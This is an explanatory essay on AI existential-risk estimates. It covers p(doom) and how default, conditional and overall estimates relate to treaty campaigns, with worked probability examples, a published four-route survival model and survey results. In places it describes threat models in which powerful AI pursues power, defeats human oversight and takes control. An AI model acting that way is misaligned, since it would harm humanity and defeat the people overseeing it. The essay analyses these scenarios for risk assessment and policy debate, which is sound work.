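# Can a high estimate of extinction risk from AI be reconciled with advocating a policy that might prevent it?

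## What does a p(doom) figure say, and why does it seem to clash with calls for action?

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting loss of control to AI. Researchers, company heads and campaigners give figures from well under 1% to above 99%. Many of those near the top of the range also campaign for laws, treaties or pauses in development that they think could prevent the catastrophe. Critics argue that this is incoherent, because someone who really expects the catastrophe has no reason to lobby for a law. Whether they are right depends heavily on which outcome the figure refers to and what the speaker assumed when giving it.

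### Probability as degree of belief

A p(doom) figure is a degree of belief, which philosophers also call a credence. A person who is 80% confident that something will happen has a credence of 0.8 in it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains. The figure can't be a frequency, like the failure rate of a light bulb, because there is only one history of AI to observe. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan wrote in 1847 that by degree of probability we really mean degree of belief. The encyclopedia's *Interpretations of Probability* places his remark at the start of a tradition that includes Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the twentieth century.

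People often use such probabilities for one-off events. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* gives the example of the first heart transplant patient, to whom the surgeon gave a 70% chance of survival even though there were no earlier transplants to count. The surgeon was also assuming that the operation would go ahead, which was too obvious to mention. A probability given on the assumption that something else is the case is a conditional estimate.

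Ramsey and de Finetti tied degrees of belief to betting. On the simplest version, if your credence in an event is 0.8, you should be willing to pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so here the ticket only illustrates how strong a belief is. Credences are "incoherent" if they would lead you to accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. For example, someone with a credence of 0.75 that an event will happen and 0.30 that it won't would pay $75 for one ticket and $30 for the other. Exactly one ticket would pay out $100, so they would lose $5 either way. To avoid this, the two credences have to add up to 1.

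A campaigner with a p(doom) of 90% passes that test as long as she assigns a 10% probability to doom not happening. Critics who call her incoherent usually mean, more loosely, that her conduct doesn't fit her belief.

A separate complaint is that the numbers are worth very little. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling", a remark repeated in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes much further. It argues that insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids from the frequency of small ones, but extinction by AI has neither a comparable past nor a reliable theory. The essay calls the resulting estimates "feelings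 dressed up as numbers". It cites a forecasting tournament in late 2022 in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other, yet the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median "superforecaster" (someone with a strong record on other questions) put it at 0.38%.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, objects more to expressing the risk as a single number than to the guesswork behind it. If you have seen three of a die's six faces, one with a star and two blank, you might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But you have firm evidence for only one star, and there could be as many as four. The single number doesn't show how much is unknown. Similarly, a p(doom) of 25% could come from somebody who thinks they understand the situation thoroughly, or from somebody who has very little evidence, which favors survival over catastrophe by three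 to one.

These are good reasons for a government to be careful with the numbers. But they don't settle the charge of incoherence, because whether people act consistently with a belief is a separate question from whether the belief is well grounded.

### From a forum comment to the front page

The suspicion that p(doom) figures fit poorly with campaigns to prevent doom is about as old as the term itself. The programmer Tim Tyler, who seems to have coined it, wondered in a May 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong why p(doom) had "been so consistently overestimated". Tyler had noticed that people who announced great dangers often also had plans to save the world, and guessed that their wish to be heroes came before their prophecies. A year later Tyler advised against asking for a p(doom) from any organisation that wanted your money to prevent the doom.

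For more than a decade hardly anyone outside that circle used it. By 2021 it was appearing in published discussions between AI safety researchers, and in 2023 it spread widely, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists began to warn in public. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the risk (Fortune, 2026). In a survey the same year, AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would lead to extinction, or to similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. The mean estimate was 14.4% and the median 5%.

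Magazines began to print ranked lists of people's p(doom) estimates. Thomas (2024), in *Are we ready for P(doom)?*, listed estimates in *The Spectator* ranging from that of Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta (less likely than an asteroid wiping us out), to that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (above 99%). The term reached the general public in September 2026, when a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

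### What a bare figure leaves open

Suppose a researcher, Ines, tells a radio host that her p(doom) is 60%, and the interview ends there. What have the listeners learned?

They don't know which event her 60% refers to. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* defines p(doom) as how strongly one believes that a superintelligence will kill all humans. Axios notes that some people mean this, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. If Ines means extinction, she presumably gives some further probability to futures in which people survive but machines run everything. If she means any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, her 60% already covers those futures, including ones in which everybody lives comfortably but no human decides anything important again. Some people who mean extinction report a p(doom) of about zero even though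 they think AI might well kill nearly everyone, because they expect it to keep a few thousand humans for study.

It is also often unclear what period a p(doom) figure covers. *The Spectator*'s definition uses "in the coming decades", forecasting tournaments tend to use 2100, and other speakers mean the next ten years. The period makes a large difference, since a 60% risk spread evenly over a century is roughly 9% a decade. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes one expert who puts the risk at 50% "given an undefined time period".

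Loose terminology probably accounts for part of the disagreement among experts, as Lohn suspects. But a speaker can easily be more precise by stating both the outcome and the date, as in "extinction by 2100."

The remaining gap is what Ines assumes about how people will respond. It is harder to notice, and the charge of incoherence depends on it. Her 60% might be the risk if governments carry on as they are, or it might already include the chance that an accident, an election or a treaty changes the course of events. The expert who left the time period undefined adds that the risk is a coin toss "especially given the approach we are taking right now". That wording could mean that the 50% holds only if the approach continues, or that it already allows for a change.

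If the host had kept her on the line, Ines could have given three different numbers, all of them sincere:

- Her default estimate is 60%. This is the risk on the supposition that policy does not change.
- Her overall estimate is 20%. This is the risk with every possible response counted, each weighted by its probability, and people also call it unconditional. It is much lower than her default estimate because she thinks governments will very probably step in, and that stepping in would help a lot.
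- Her estimate conditional on superintelligence is 80%. This is the risk on the supposition that somebody builds AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. It is higher than her default estimate because developers might fail to get that far even if no government stops them.

The numbers are consistent. Her overall estimate is an average of the risk with and without a policy change, weighted by how likely she thinks the change is.

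If policy does not change, laws, treaties and official practice stay as they are, and developers go on as they otherwise would, including with their safety work. A default estimate is the risk under those conditions, not the risk if nobody does anything. Even without new policy, companies put some effort into making their systems controllable, because customers won't pay for a product that ignores their instructions. The default is harder to describe for AI than for an asteroid, which follows its path unless somebody pushes it, because AI's development depends on what people do. Two people can therefore disagree about what would happen under unchanged policy, as well as about how dangerous it would be.

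Public statements often give estimates that are conditional on superintelligence being built, and readers can easily mistake these for forecasts of what will happen. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and joined the company's board in September 2026, wrote that "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment" he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently. Axios quotes the line in an article about the odds of extinction. But Christiano's prediction assumes both that someone builds superintelligence and that alignment has not improved enough by then, and he gives no probability there for either.

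Low figures are just as hard to interpret. One person's p(doom) is 5% because they think advanced AI will be fairly harmless. Another also says 5%, but thinks advanced AI would be lethal if companies rushed ahead, and trusts humanity not to let that happen. A table like Thomas's would list them identically, even though their default estimates are very different.

### The alleged contradiction

Critics put the charge in three ways, which rest on different readings of the number and don't all have the same target.

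Some critics accept a high p(doom) figure but reject the campaign, arguing that if we are doomed, campaigning is pointless. The Spectator describes people with a high p(doom) who argue that "there's no point in having children or planning much for the future". If there is no point in planning, there would seem to be none in drafting a treaty. The objection depends on the figure being very high. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has given 99.99%, which leaves one chance in ten thousand for everything anyone might try. At 10%, hardly anybody would say we are doomed. The objection also assumes that the figure already accounts for the campaign and its likely effects. Forlini (2026) makes a milder objection in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, faulting Coxon for giving a warning without saying what anyone is supposed to do about it.

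The critic may instead accept that the campaign is sincere and argue that, if campaigning could work, the figure is an exaggeration. A person who asks for a treaty presumably thinks that governments might sign it and that it might hold. The probability she gives to that and her p(doom) can't add up to more than 1. An overall estimate of 95% leaves 5% for all the ways in which things could go right, including a treaty that works, a technical solution, or an AI that turns out to be benign. If she thinks the treaty alone has a one in four chance of coming about and averting the catastrophe, her overall estimate can be at most 75%. The critic therefore concludes that she has inflated her estimate.

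Critics can usually find a motive for giving a high estimate. Tyler suspected heroism and fundraising. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* suggests that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Axios reports that when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10%, some people took it for "fear marketing" shortly before the company's stock market flotation. These possible motives don't affect the arithmetic, but they may explain why critics are quicker to suspect exaggeration than to ask which estimate they have heard.

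Another objection is that if the figure is low, we need no policy. It is aimed at a speaker whose estimate already assumes that humanity will respond. Suppose Ines goes back on the radio and says that, all things considered, she puts the risk at 20%. The host is relieved, and asks why parliament should get involved when the odds are four to one in our favour.

Part of the answer depends on what counts as low, and 20% is a strange figure to call low. Even *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that a 10% risk over a few decades, if anyone could establish it, would make AI risk a top priority for society, and Axios points out that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane or a drug. The argument is more tempting at the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it rests on the assumption that the law can leave a risk alone if people will probably deal with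 it, not on any particular threshold.

Ines can be criticized whichever number she gives, since she holds both a high one and a low one. A host who hears 80% or 60% can ask her why she bothers, or accuse her of raising a false alarm. If she answers with 20%, the same host can tell her that the problem is resolving itself.

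## How do default and overall estimates fit together?

Ines's 60% and her 20% are both estimates of the risk of the same catastrophe, and a simple calculation connects them. An example with one policy shows how. Marta campaigns for an international treaty against building superintelligence. She puts the risk at 90% if there is no treaty, and at 10% if governments adopt one and carry it out. She thinks there is a 20% chance that they will. Her overall estimate follows from these three numbers.

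### One policy, two branches

Marta considers 100 possible futures equally likely. In 20 of them, governments adopt the treaty, and 2 of those 20 end in catastrophe. In the other 80, there is no treaty, and 72 of those end in catastrophe. That makes 74 catastrophes in total, so her overall estimate is 74%.

The general rule is the law of total probability. A catastrophe happens either with the treaty in force or without it, and never both, so the probabilities of those two cases add up to the overall risk. The probability of each case is the chance of ending up in that situation multiplied by the risk once there:

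> overall risk = (chance of the policy × risk under the policy) + (chance of no policy × default risk)

For Marta, that is (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74.

Now suppose Marta's campaign raises the chance of a treaty from 20% to 25%. Her overall estimate becomes (0.25 × 0.1) + (0.75 × 0.9) = 0.70, down from 0.74. If the catastrophe is extinction, a drop of four percentage points saves, on average, more than 300 million of the people now alive. So Marta has an excellent reason to campaign, even though her p(doom) is high and already accounts for the possibility of a treaty.

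A quicker way to get the same answer is to subtract the chance of the policy times its effect from the default estimate, here 0.9 − (0.2 × 0.8). Each extra percentage point on the chance of a treaty lowers the overall estimate by 0.8 of a point. This attributes the whole gap between 90% and 10% to the treaty, which is an assumption for now, since governments willing to sign might also be more careful in other ways.

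Marta's overall estimate will change with the political news even if her view of AI stays the same. She will say 10% if the treaty comes into force and governments carry it out, and 90% if the talks collapse for good.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how likely someone thinks intervention is. Ines's default estimate was 60% and her overall estimate was 20%. If she thinks government intervention would leave a 10% risk, she must think intervention is 80% likely, because (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.2. Even if she thought intervention would remove the risk completely, she would still have to think it two-thirds likely.

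If more than one policy might change, "no treaty" doesn't always mean "no change in policy", so the formula needs more branches. Suppose Marta also sees a 30% chance that there will be no treaty but the leading countries will pass strict licensing laws, and thinks the risk would then be 60%. That leaves a 50% chance that policy does not change, with the risk at 90%. Her overall estimate is now 0.02 + 0.18 + 0.45, or 65%.

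### The same total from opposite beliefs

You can't tell from an overall estimate alone whether a policy would work. Suppose two of Marta's colleagues both put the overall risk of extinction at 50%. One agrees with her that the risk is 90% without the treaty and 10% with it, but thinks the treaty has a 50% chance of being adopted, so the overall risk is (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5. The other thinks the treaty is useless and the risk is 50% whether or not anyone signs it, so the chance of adoption doesn't affect this colleague's overall estimate.

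If the chance of a treaty rises by ten percentage points, the first colleague's overall estimate falls to 42% and the second's stays at 50%. So the first should campaign for the treaty, while the second should spend the time on something else.

An overall estimate is an average of the risk with the policy and the risk without it, so it lies between the two. Anyone who thinks the policy would help must therefore have a default estimate at least as high as their overall one. The default estimate can be much higher. For example, someone could put the default risk at 90% and the overall risk at 15% if they were confident enough that an effective policy was coming.

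### How pessimistic can a campaigner be?

The critics are right that a treaty can't be likelier to come about and succeed than humanity is to survive. To turn this into an exact limit, call the overall risk *p* and the risk under the policy *q*. Survival then has a probability of 1 − *p*, and a policy that comes about and succeeds has a probability of (chance of the policy) × (1 − *q*), so:

> chance of the policy ≤ (1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)

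| Overall risk (*p*) | Highest chance of the policy if it leaves a 10% risk | Highest chance of the policy if it leaves a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.6% | 100% |
| 90% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 95% | 5.6% | 10% |
| 99% | 1.1% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 0.011% | 0.02% |

These figures are ceilings that apply only to someone who is certain of catastrophe without the policy. Someone whose overall estimate is 95%, but who sees a 3% chance of surviving without a treaty, must put the chance of an effective treaty at about 2.3%, below the ceiling of 5.6%.

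So a near-certain pessimist can campaign for a treaty without contradicting herself, but she must think the campaign is unlikely to prevent extinction. If she thinks a treaty is likely, she must also think it would hardly help. She can't combine an overall estimate of 99% with Marta's hopes for the treaty, because a 20% chance of a treaty that cuts the risk to 10% caps the overall estimate at 82%, however high the risk without one. If Yampolskiy's 99.99% is an overall estimate, it allows at most a 1 in 9,000 chance of a treaty as effective as the one Marta hopes for. Read the same way, Yudkowsky's "above 99%" allows a chance of less than about 1.1%, though that reading may not be right.

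The limit also applies to the campaign. If a 99% estimate already counts the campaigning the speaker expects, all of that campaigning can lower the risk by at most one percentage point, because the risk without it couldn't be above 100%. A one-point reduction would still save tens of millions of lives on average, but a campaigner with such an estimate shouldn't tell supporters that victory is within reach.

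None of this applies to a default estimate, which assumes that policy does not change. A person can put the risk of extinction at 99% by default and at 10% if a treaty is adopted. If they think a treaty has an even chance of being adopted, their overall estimate is 54.5%.

### A published calculation with a ban in it

Marta's numbers are invented. For a real calculation that gives a ban its own place, the best example is by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, which the journal *Philosophy of AI* published in 2025. The three philosophers start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of the premises must be false, and the paper describes two ways for each of them to fail:

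- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any extremely powerful AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

"Extremely powerful" means capable of threatening humanity's survival. That might not take superintelligence, since millions of human-level systems controlling the economy and weapons could be enough. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a state in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a world governed by AI systems in which people still run their own private lives, so it is narrower than existential catastrophe. The period is a few thousand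 years.

Cappelen and colleagues estimate p(doom) by comparing humanity's position to a series of up to four coin tosses. The first is for a technical plateau, the second for the ban, the third for alignment and the fourth for oversight. Humanity survives as soon as one coin lands heads, and is destroyed only if all four land tails. The coins can have different biases, and p(doom) is the four chances of tails multiplied together.

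Each route's chance of success has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier routes have failed, because the routes can fail for related reasons. The paper points out that AI systems in strategic conflict with humanity would also be harder to oversee. Someone who estimated the chance of successful oversight without assuming that alignment had failed would probably get a p(doom) that is too low.

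The paper gives results for five imaginary people. The four middle columns of the table show each route's chance of success if the earlier routes have failed. The last column, which isn't in the paper, sets the chance of a ban to zero and leaves the other three chances unchanged.

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) | P(doom) with no chance of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
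| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

The "cultural plateau fan" thinks a ban is the most likely of the four routes, yet her p(doom) is still close to one half. Critics call this sort of person incoherent, but her arithmetic is correct. She gives a ban a 30% chance and puts the risk without one at 68.4%, so her overall risk is 0.7 × 0.684, or 47.9%. If a campaign raised the chance of a ban to 50%, her figure would fall to 34.2%.

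The formula's other term, the risk under the policy, drops out because it is zero. A ban counts as a cultural plateau only if it keeps dangerous AI from appearing for thousands of years. The 30% is therefore the chance of a ban that works for that long, which is much harder to achieve than getting one signed. The 68.4% isn't quite a default estimate, since alignment and oversight might depend partly on new laws.

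All five p(doom) figures are overall estimates, so they already take into account the chance of a ban. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that the probability of doom "conditional on a safety strategy" may be more relevant for choosing what to do, because the overall figure includes assumptions about which choices people will make. It's a pity that they say this only in a footnote, because anyone who wants to use the paper to decide on a ban has to work out the conditional figures themselves.

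Relating the two estimates would be harder still with a formula that has no separate term for a ban. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) multiplies the chance that transformative AI arrives by the chance that it takes over and the chance that it is either misaligned or impossible to correct. The first factor could account for a ban, but it would not separate the effect of a ban from the chance that the technology doesn't work.

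Cappelen and colleagues argue for a p(doom) of at least 5%. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. That leaves a 20% chance that it will become extremely powerful. To keep the overall risk below 5%, you would need to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will then succeed. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties facing both make that much confidence hard to justify. The arithmetic is correct, but whether 75% is too confident depends entirely on how serious those difficulties are.

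Two smaller claims in the paper need correcting. A "hesitant pessimist" who gives each route between 5% and 25% should get a p(doom) between 32% and 81%, not 24% and 81% as the paper says. The paper also says the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that is the ratio between their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival, 99.99% and 34.4%, differ by a factor of about three.

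### Where the chance of a ban comes from

Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to a ban. There is no global agreement that AI threatens humanity's survival, governments and companies are tempted by the benefits, and any country that stops alone leaves its rivals to carry on. On the lack of agreement, they quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2024 described the evidence as "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". They think an accident might change minds, as nuclear accidents made it harder to build reactors. Accidents don't always lead to bans, though, since cars kill over a million people a year and are still legal.

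Cappelen and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that safety work that prevents a serious but survivable accident may also prevent the ban that the accident would have brought about. If safety research lowered Marta's default estimate from 90% to 85% but, by keeping the public calm, halved the chance of a treaty from 20% to 10%, her overall estimate would rise from 74% to 77.5%. The numbers are made up, and Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that anyone should let accidents happen. But it would be a mistake to assume that improving one term of the formula leaves the others unchanged.

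Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that accidents are a good route to a ban, partly because there may be no warning before the fatal one. They put more hope in the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered in December 2025 that labor unrest has usually delayed technologies without stopping them permanently, and that unrest in Europe would do little to change policy in the United States or China. Neither side gives probabilities for these claims. The chance that the policy will be adopted is often the least certain figure in an overall estimate, and people who agree completely about the technology can differ on that chance by a factor of ten.

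### What the critics made of the calculation

The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the four routes may not be the only ones. For example, many superhuman AI systems might exist, with none able to take over because the others would stop it. Every missing route makes p(doom) too high, so the method gives an upper bound. Adding a fifth route with a 20% chance of success would lower the cultural plateau fan's estimate from 47.9% to 38.3%. Dung thinks a catch-all category for "anything else" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle and are happy to add Dung's route to the list, but they doubt their method overestimates the risk by much.

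Another critic, Rory Svarc (2025), disputes the argument behind the third coin in *Defending Alignment*. The original paper argued that AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours and will seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Svarc replies that conflict needn't end in destruction, as nation-states with conflicting goals show, and that a father may want some power to look after his children without wanting ever more of it. To show that alignment will probably fail, one would have to show that AI systems would pursue power even if that meant destroying humanity.

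Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to much of this, but they answer that states keep the peace partly by deterring each other, which humans may not be able to do with a vastly more powerful AI. They also say that they never called alignment extremely unlikely. Their claim was about the probability of alignment if somebody develops extremely powerful AI, and they meant their arguments to lower that probability, not to prove that alignment will fail.

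Svarc did notice the condition, and calls the claim he is attacking "explicitly conditional", but it is still easy to overlook. The alignment fan gives a 72% chance that there is no technical plateau and no ban, and a 50% chance that alignment fails if so. The chance of reaching a world with extremely powerful, misaligned AI is therefore 36%, rather than the 50% a reader might assume from the second figure alone. Oversight might still save us in that world, which lowers the overall estimate to 21.6%.

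## Which published estimates already count on a policy response?

Very few people who publish an estimate of AI risk say what they assume about laws and treaties. The clearest exception is the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6 from all causes and 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI. The book explains why these are overall estimates.

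### Ord's two bullets

Ord wrote that his estimates "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together" and start taking the risks very seriously. They would have been "substantially higher" if he had assumed that concern and resources would stay where they were. In his analogy, humanity was heading towards Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, but he expected it to remove one before pulling the trigger.

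Taken literally, Ord's revolver image implies that the expected response halves the risk, from 1 in 3 (two bullets in six chambers) to 1 in 6 (one bullet). But he qualified the image with "perhaps" and gave no separate number for business as usual.

Ord preferred the overall figure because the one that assumes no response would overstate the chance of a catastrophe. That is a good reason if readers want to know what to expect. The overall figure also suits readers who wonder whether to do more than people will do anyway, since it measures the risk that extra effort could still remove. Ord thought there might just be time to remove that risk too. But anyone deciding whether the expected response is worth having also needs to know how high the risk would be without it.

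Ord's business-as-usual estimate is also a bit more pessimistic than a default estimate, which holds only policy fixed. Ord holds concern and spending fixed too, so safety research wouldn't grow even if companies wanted it to. His default estimate would presumably lie between 1 in 6 and 1 in 3.

Ord wasn't counting on a ban either. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about *The Precipice* (2020), he said he didn't recommend trying to slow technology down, because a country that held back would see others run ahead, and the few people who cared about the long-term future would only annoy those they were trying to convince. He hoped instead for better institutions, including international ones that help countries act in their common interest.

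Ord explained his 1 in 10 estimate for AI in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He saw about a 50% chance that humanity would create something more intelligent than itself this century and, if it did, a 20% chance that humanity would lose control of its future. The 20% includes the effect of the precautions he expected people to take by then.

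*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means anything from about 3% to 30%. That range is wider than the gap between a one-in-six risk and a one-in-three risk. The same post notes that "unaligned AI" may or may not include the deliberate misuse of AI systems that follow instructions.

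By February 2024, the United States and Britain had set up AI safety institutes, and 28 countries and the European Union had signed a joint declaration on AI risk. Yet in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that none of his numbers had moved very far. He described the changes in AI as mixed, partly because the largest technology companies had begun to race each other. An estimate like his shouldn't fall much when governments respond, because it already factors in that they probably would.

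### What the surveys asked

Surveys could settle the matter by telling respondents what to assume about policy, but they almost never do.

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

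The question doesn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would count. It doesn't mention policy either, so a literal answer would account for whatever governments might do before 2100. But some respondents may have pictured the present course continuing. One commented that competition between companies and countries means we will build superintelligence, which would make a treaty unlikely.

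When the same people were asked which fields most needed significantly more resources, they favored advocacy and policy work, and only 15% chose technical safety research. They are not a neutral sample, since they already work on these risks, and one critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views. But wanting more policy work is consistent with an overall estimate of 25%, as it was with Marta's 74%.

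The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run four rounds since 2016. For the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Each person received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random:

- The basic version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.
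- Another version added "within the next 100 years". The familiar 14.4% mean comes from this version.
- The remaining version asked about the same outcome if it came from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median was 10% and the mean 19.4%.

None of these mentions regulation. A separate question asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. It did not specify what policies would be in place. The median estimate for the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

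The answers aren't very consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet the researchers asked about it gave higher figures. The mean was lower when the question assumed that the machines exist, though that assumption should, if anything, raise the risk. (That question also asked people to divide 100% among several outcomes, which may have lowered the figure.) If respondents didn't keep track of conditions stated in the question, I wouldn't trust them to have handled an unstated one consistently.

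AI Impacts published the newest survey round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Among the 1,580 respondents in the analysis, the median answer to the basic question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. The writer Richard Hanania writes that a quarter of researchers said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more.

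The doubling is hard to interpret. Researchers may have come to see AI as more dangerous. They may also have expected it sooner, since their median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 to 2042, or lost some faith in governments. Unless the estimates assume a fixed policy, any of these changes could produce the same rise.

Politics could also lower the figure. In 2023, about 35% of researchers told Grace and colleagues that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a different survey in which more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier development. If researchers also come to expect a slowdown, their overall estimates should fall, even if they think the technology is as dangerous as before.

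The 2022 forecasting tournament let participants make their own assumptions about policy. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. One participant later recalled that the main disagreement was over whether AI would transform the world this century, which suggests that the eightfold gap came more from differing views about the technology than about policy.

In late spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and forecasters about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. This event is much broader than extinction, so the answers can't simply replace those from the tournament.

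### A question that did fix the policy

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, added an instruction to the basic AI Impacts question: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." They surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026, in which Soares presented the argument of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

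These are default estimates, or close to it. "Largely unimpeded" might mean less interference than current law allows, which would make the assumed conditions slightly worse than those under unchanged policy.

The difference between the audience's 50% and the researchers' 5% doesn't measure how much people expect from governments. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers. Kestin and Soares say the added instruction may have raised the answers, but their survey can't show by how much.

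AI Impacts could easily run a better test. According to its *FAQ*, the group already assigns different wordings at random to see whether they change the answers. Adding a version with the instruction about companies would show how far researchers' estimates depend on an expected response.

### Figures from well-known people

Estimates by individuals are usually even less explicit about whether they assume a policy response. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes two of them. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20%. Amodei of Anthropic gave a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Neither quotation mentions policy.

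The same goes for Hinton's statement in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", reported in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% over the same period also appears without stated conditions in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

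The ambiguity matters little when arguing for a treaty. If Bengio's 20% is a default estimate, the proposal uses it correctly. If it is an overall estimate and he thinks a treaty would help, then his default estimate is at least 20%, and the proposal understates the case for a treaty.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that expert estimates are highly sensitive to assumptions about how institutions will respond. Among the best-known figures, though, only Ord's and those from Harvard come with the assumption attached:

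| Estimate | Figure | Outcome and period | Assumption about policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 1 in 6 (AI: 1 in 10) | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | Counts expected responses |
| Harvard audience, March 2026 | Median 40–60% before the talk | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no date | Companies "largely unimpeded" |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Median 25% | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | Not stated |
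| AI researchers, December 2024 | Median 10% | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no date | Not stated |
| Tournament, 2022 | Median 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Not stated |
| Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic", no date | Not stated |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization, no date | Not stated |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% | AI kills everyone within a decade | Not stated |

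A question or remark that doesn't mention policy is, strictly speaking, about the overall risk. But Ord observed that people often assume business as usual when they estimate future risks, so some figures given without mention of policy may not be estimates of the overall risk.

### When a low figure depends on the law it is used against

Some people give a very low p(doom) because they expect humanity to see the danger and slow down. They can be more afraid of unrestrained AI than somebody whose p(doom) is 20%.

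Henrik, a hypothetical economist, puts the risk at 30% without regulation and at 1% with it. He is 95% sure that regulation is coming, so his overall estimate is (0.95 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.30) = 0.0245, or about 2.5%.

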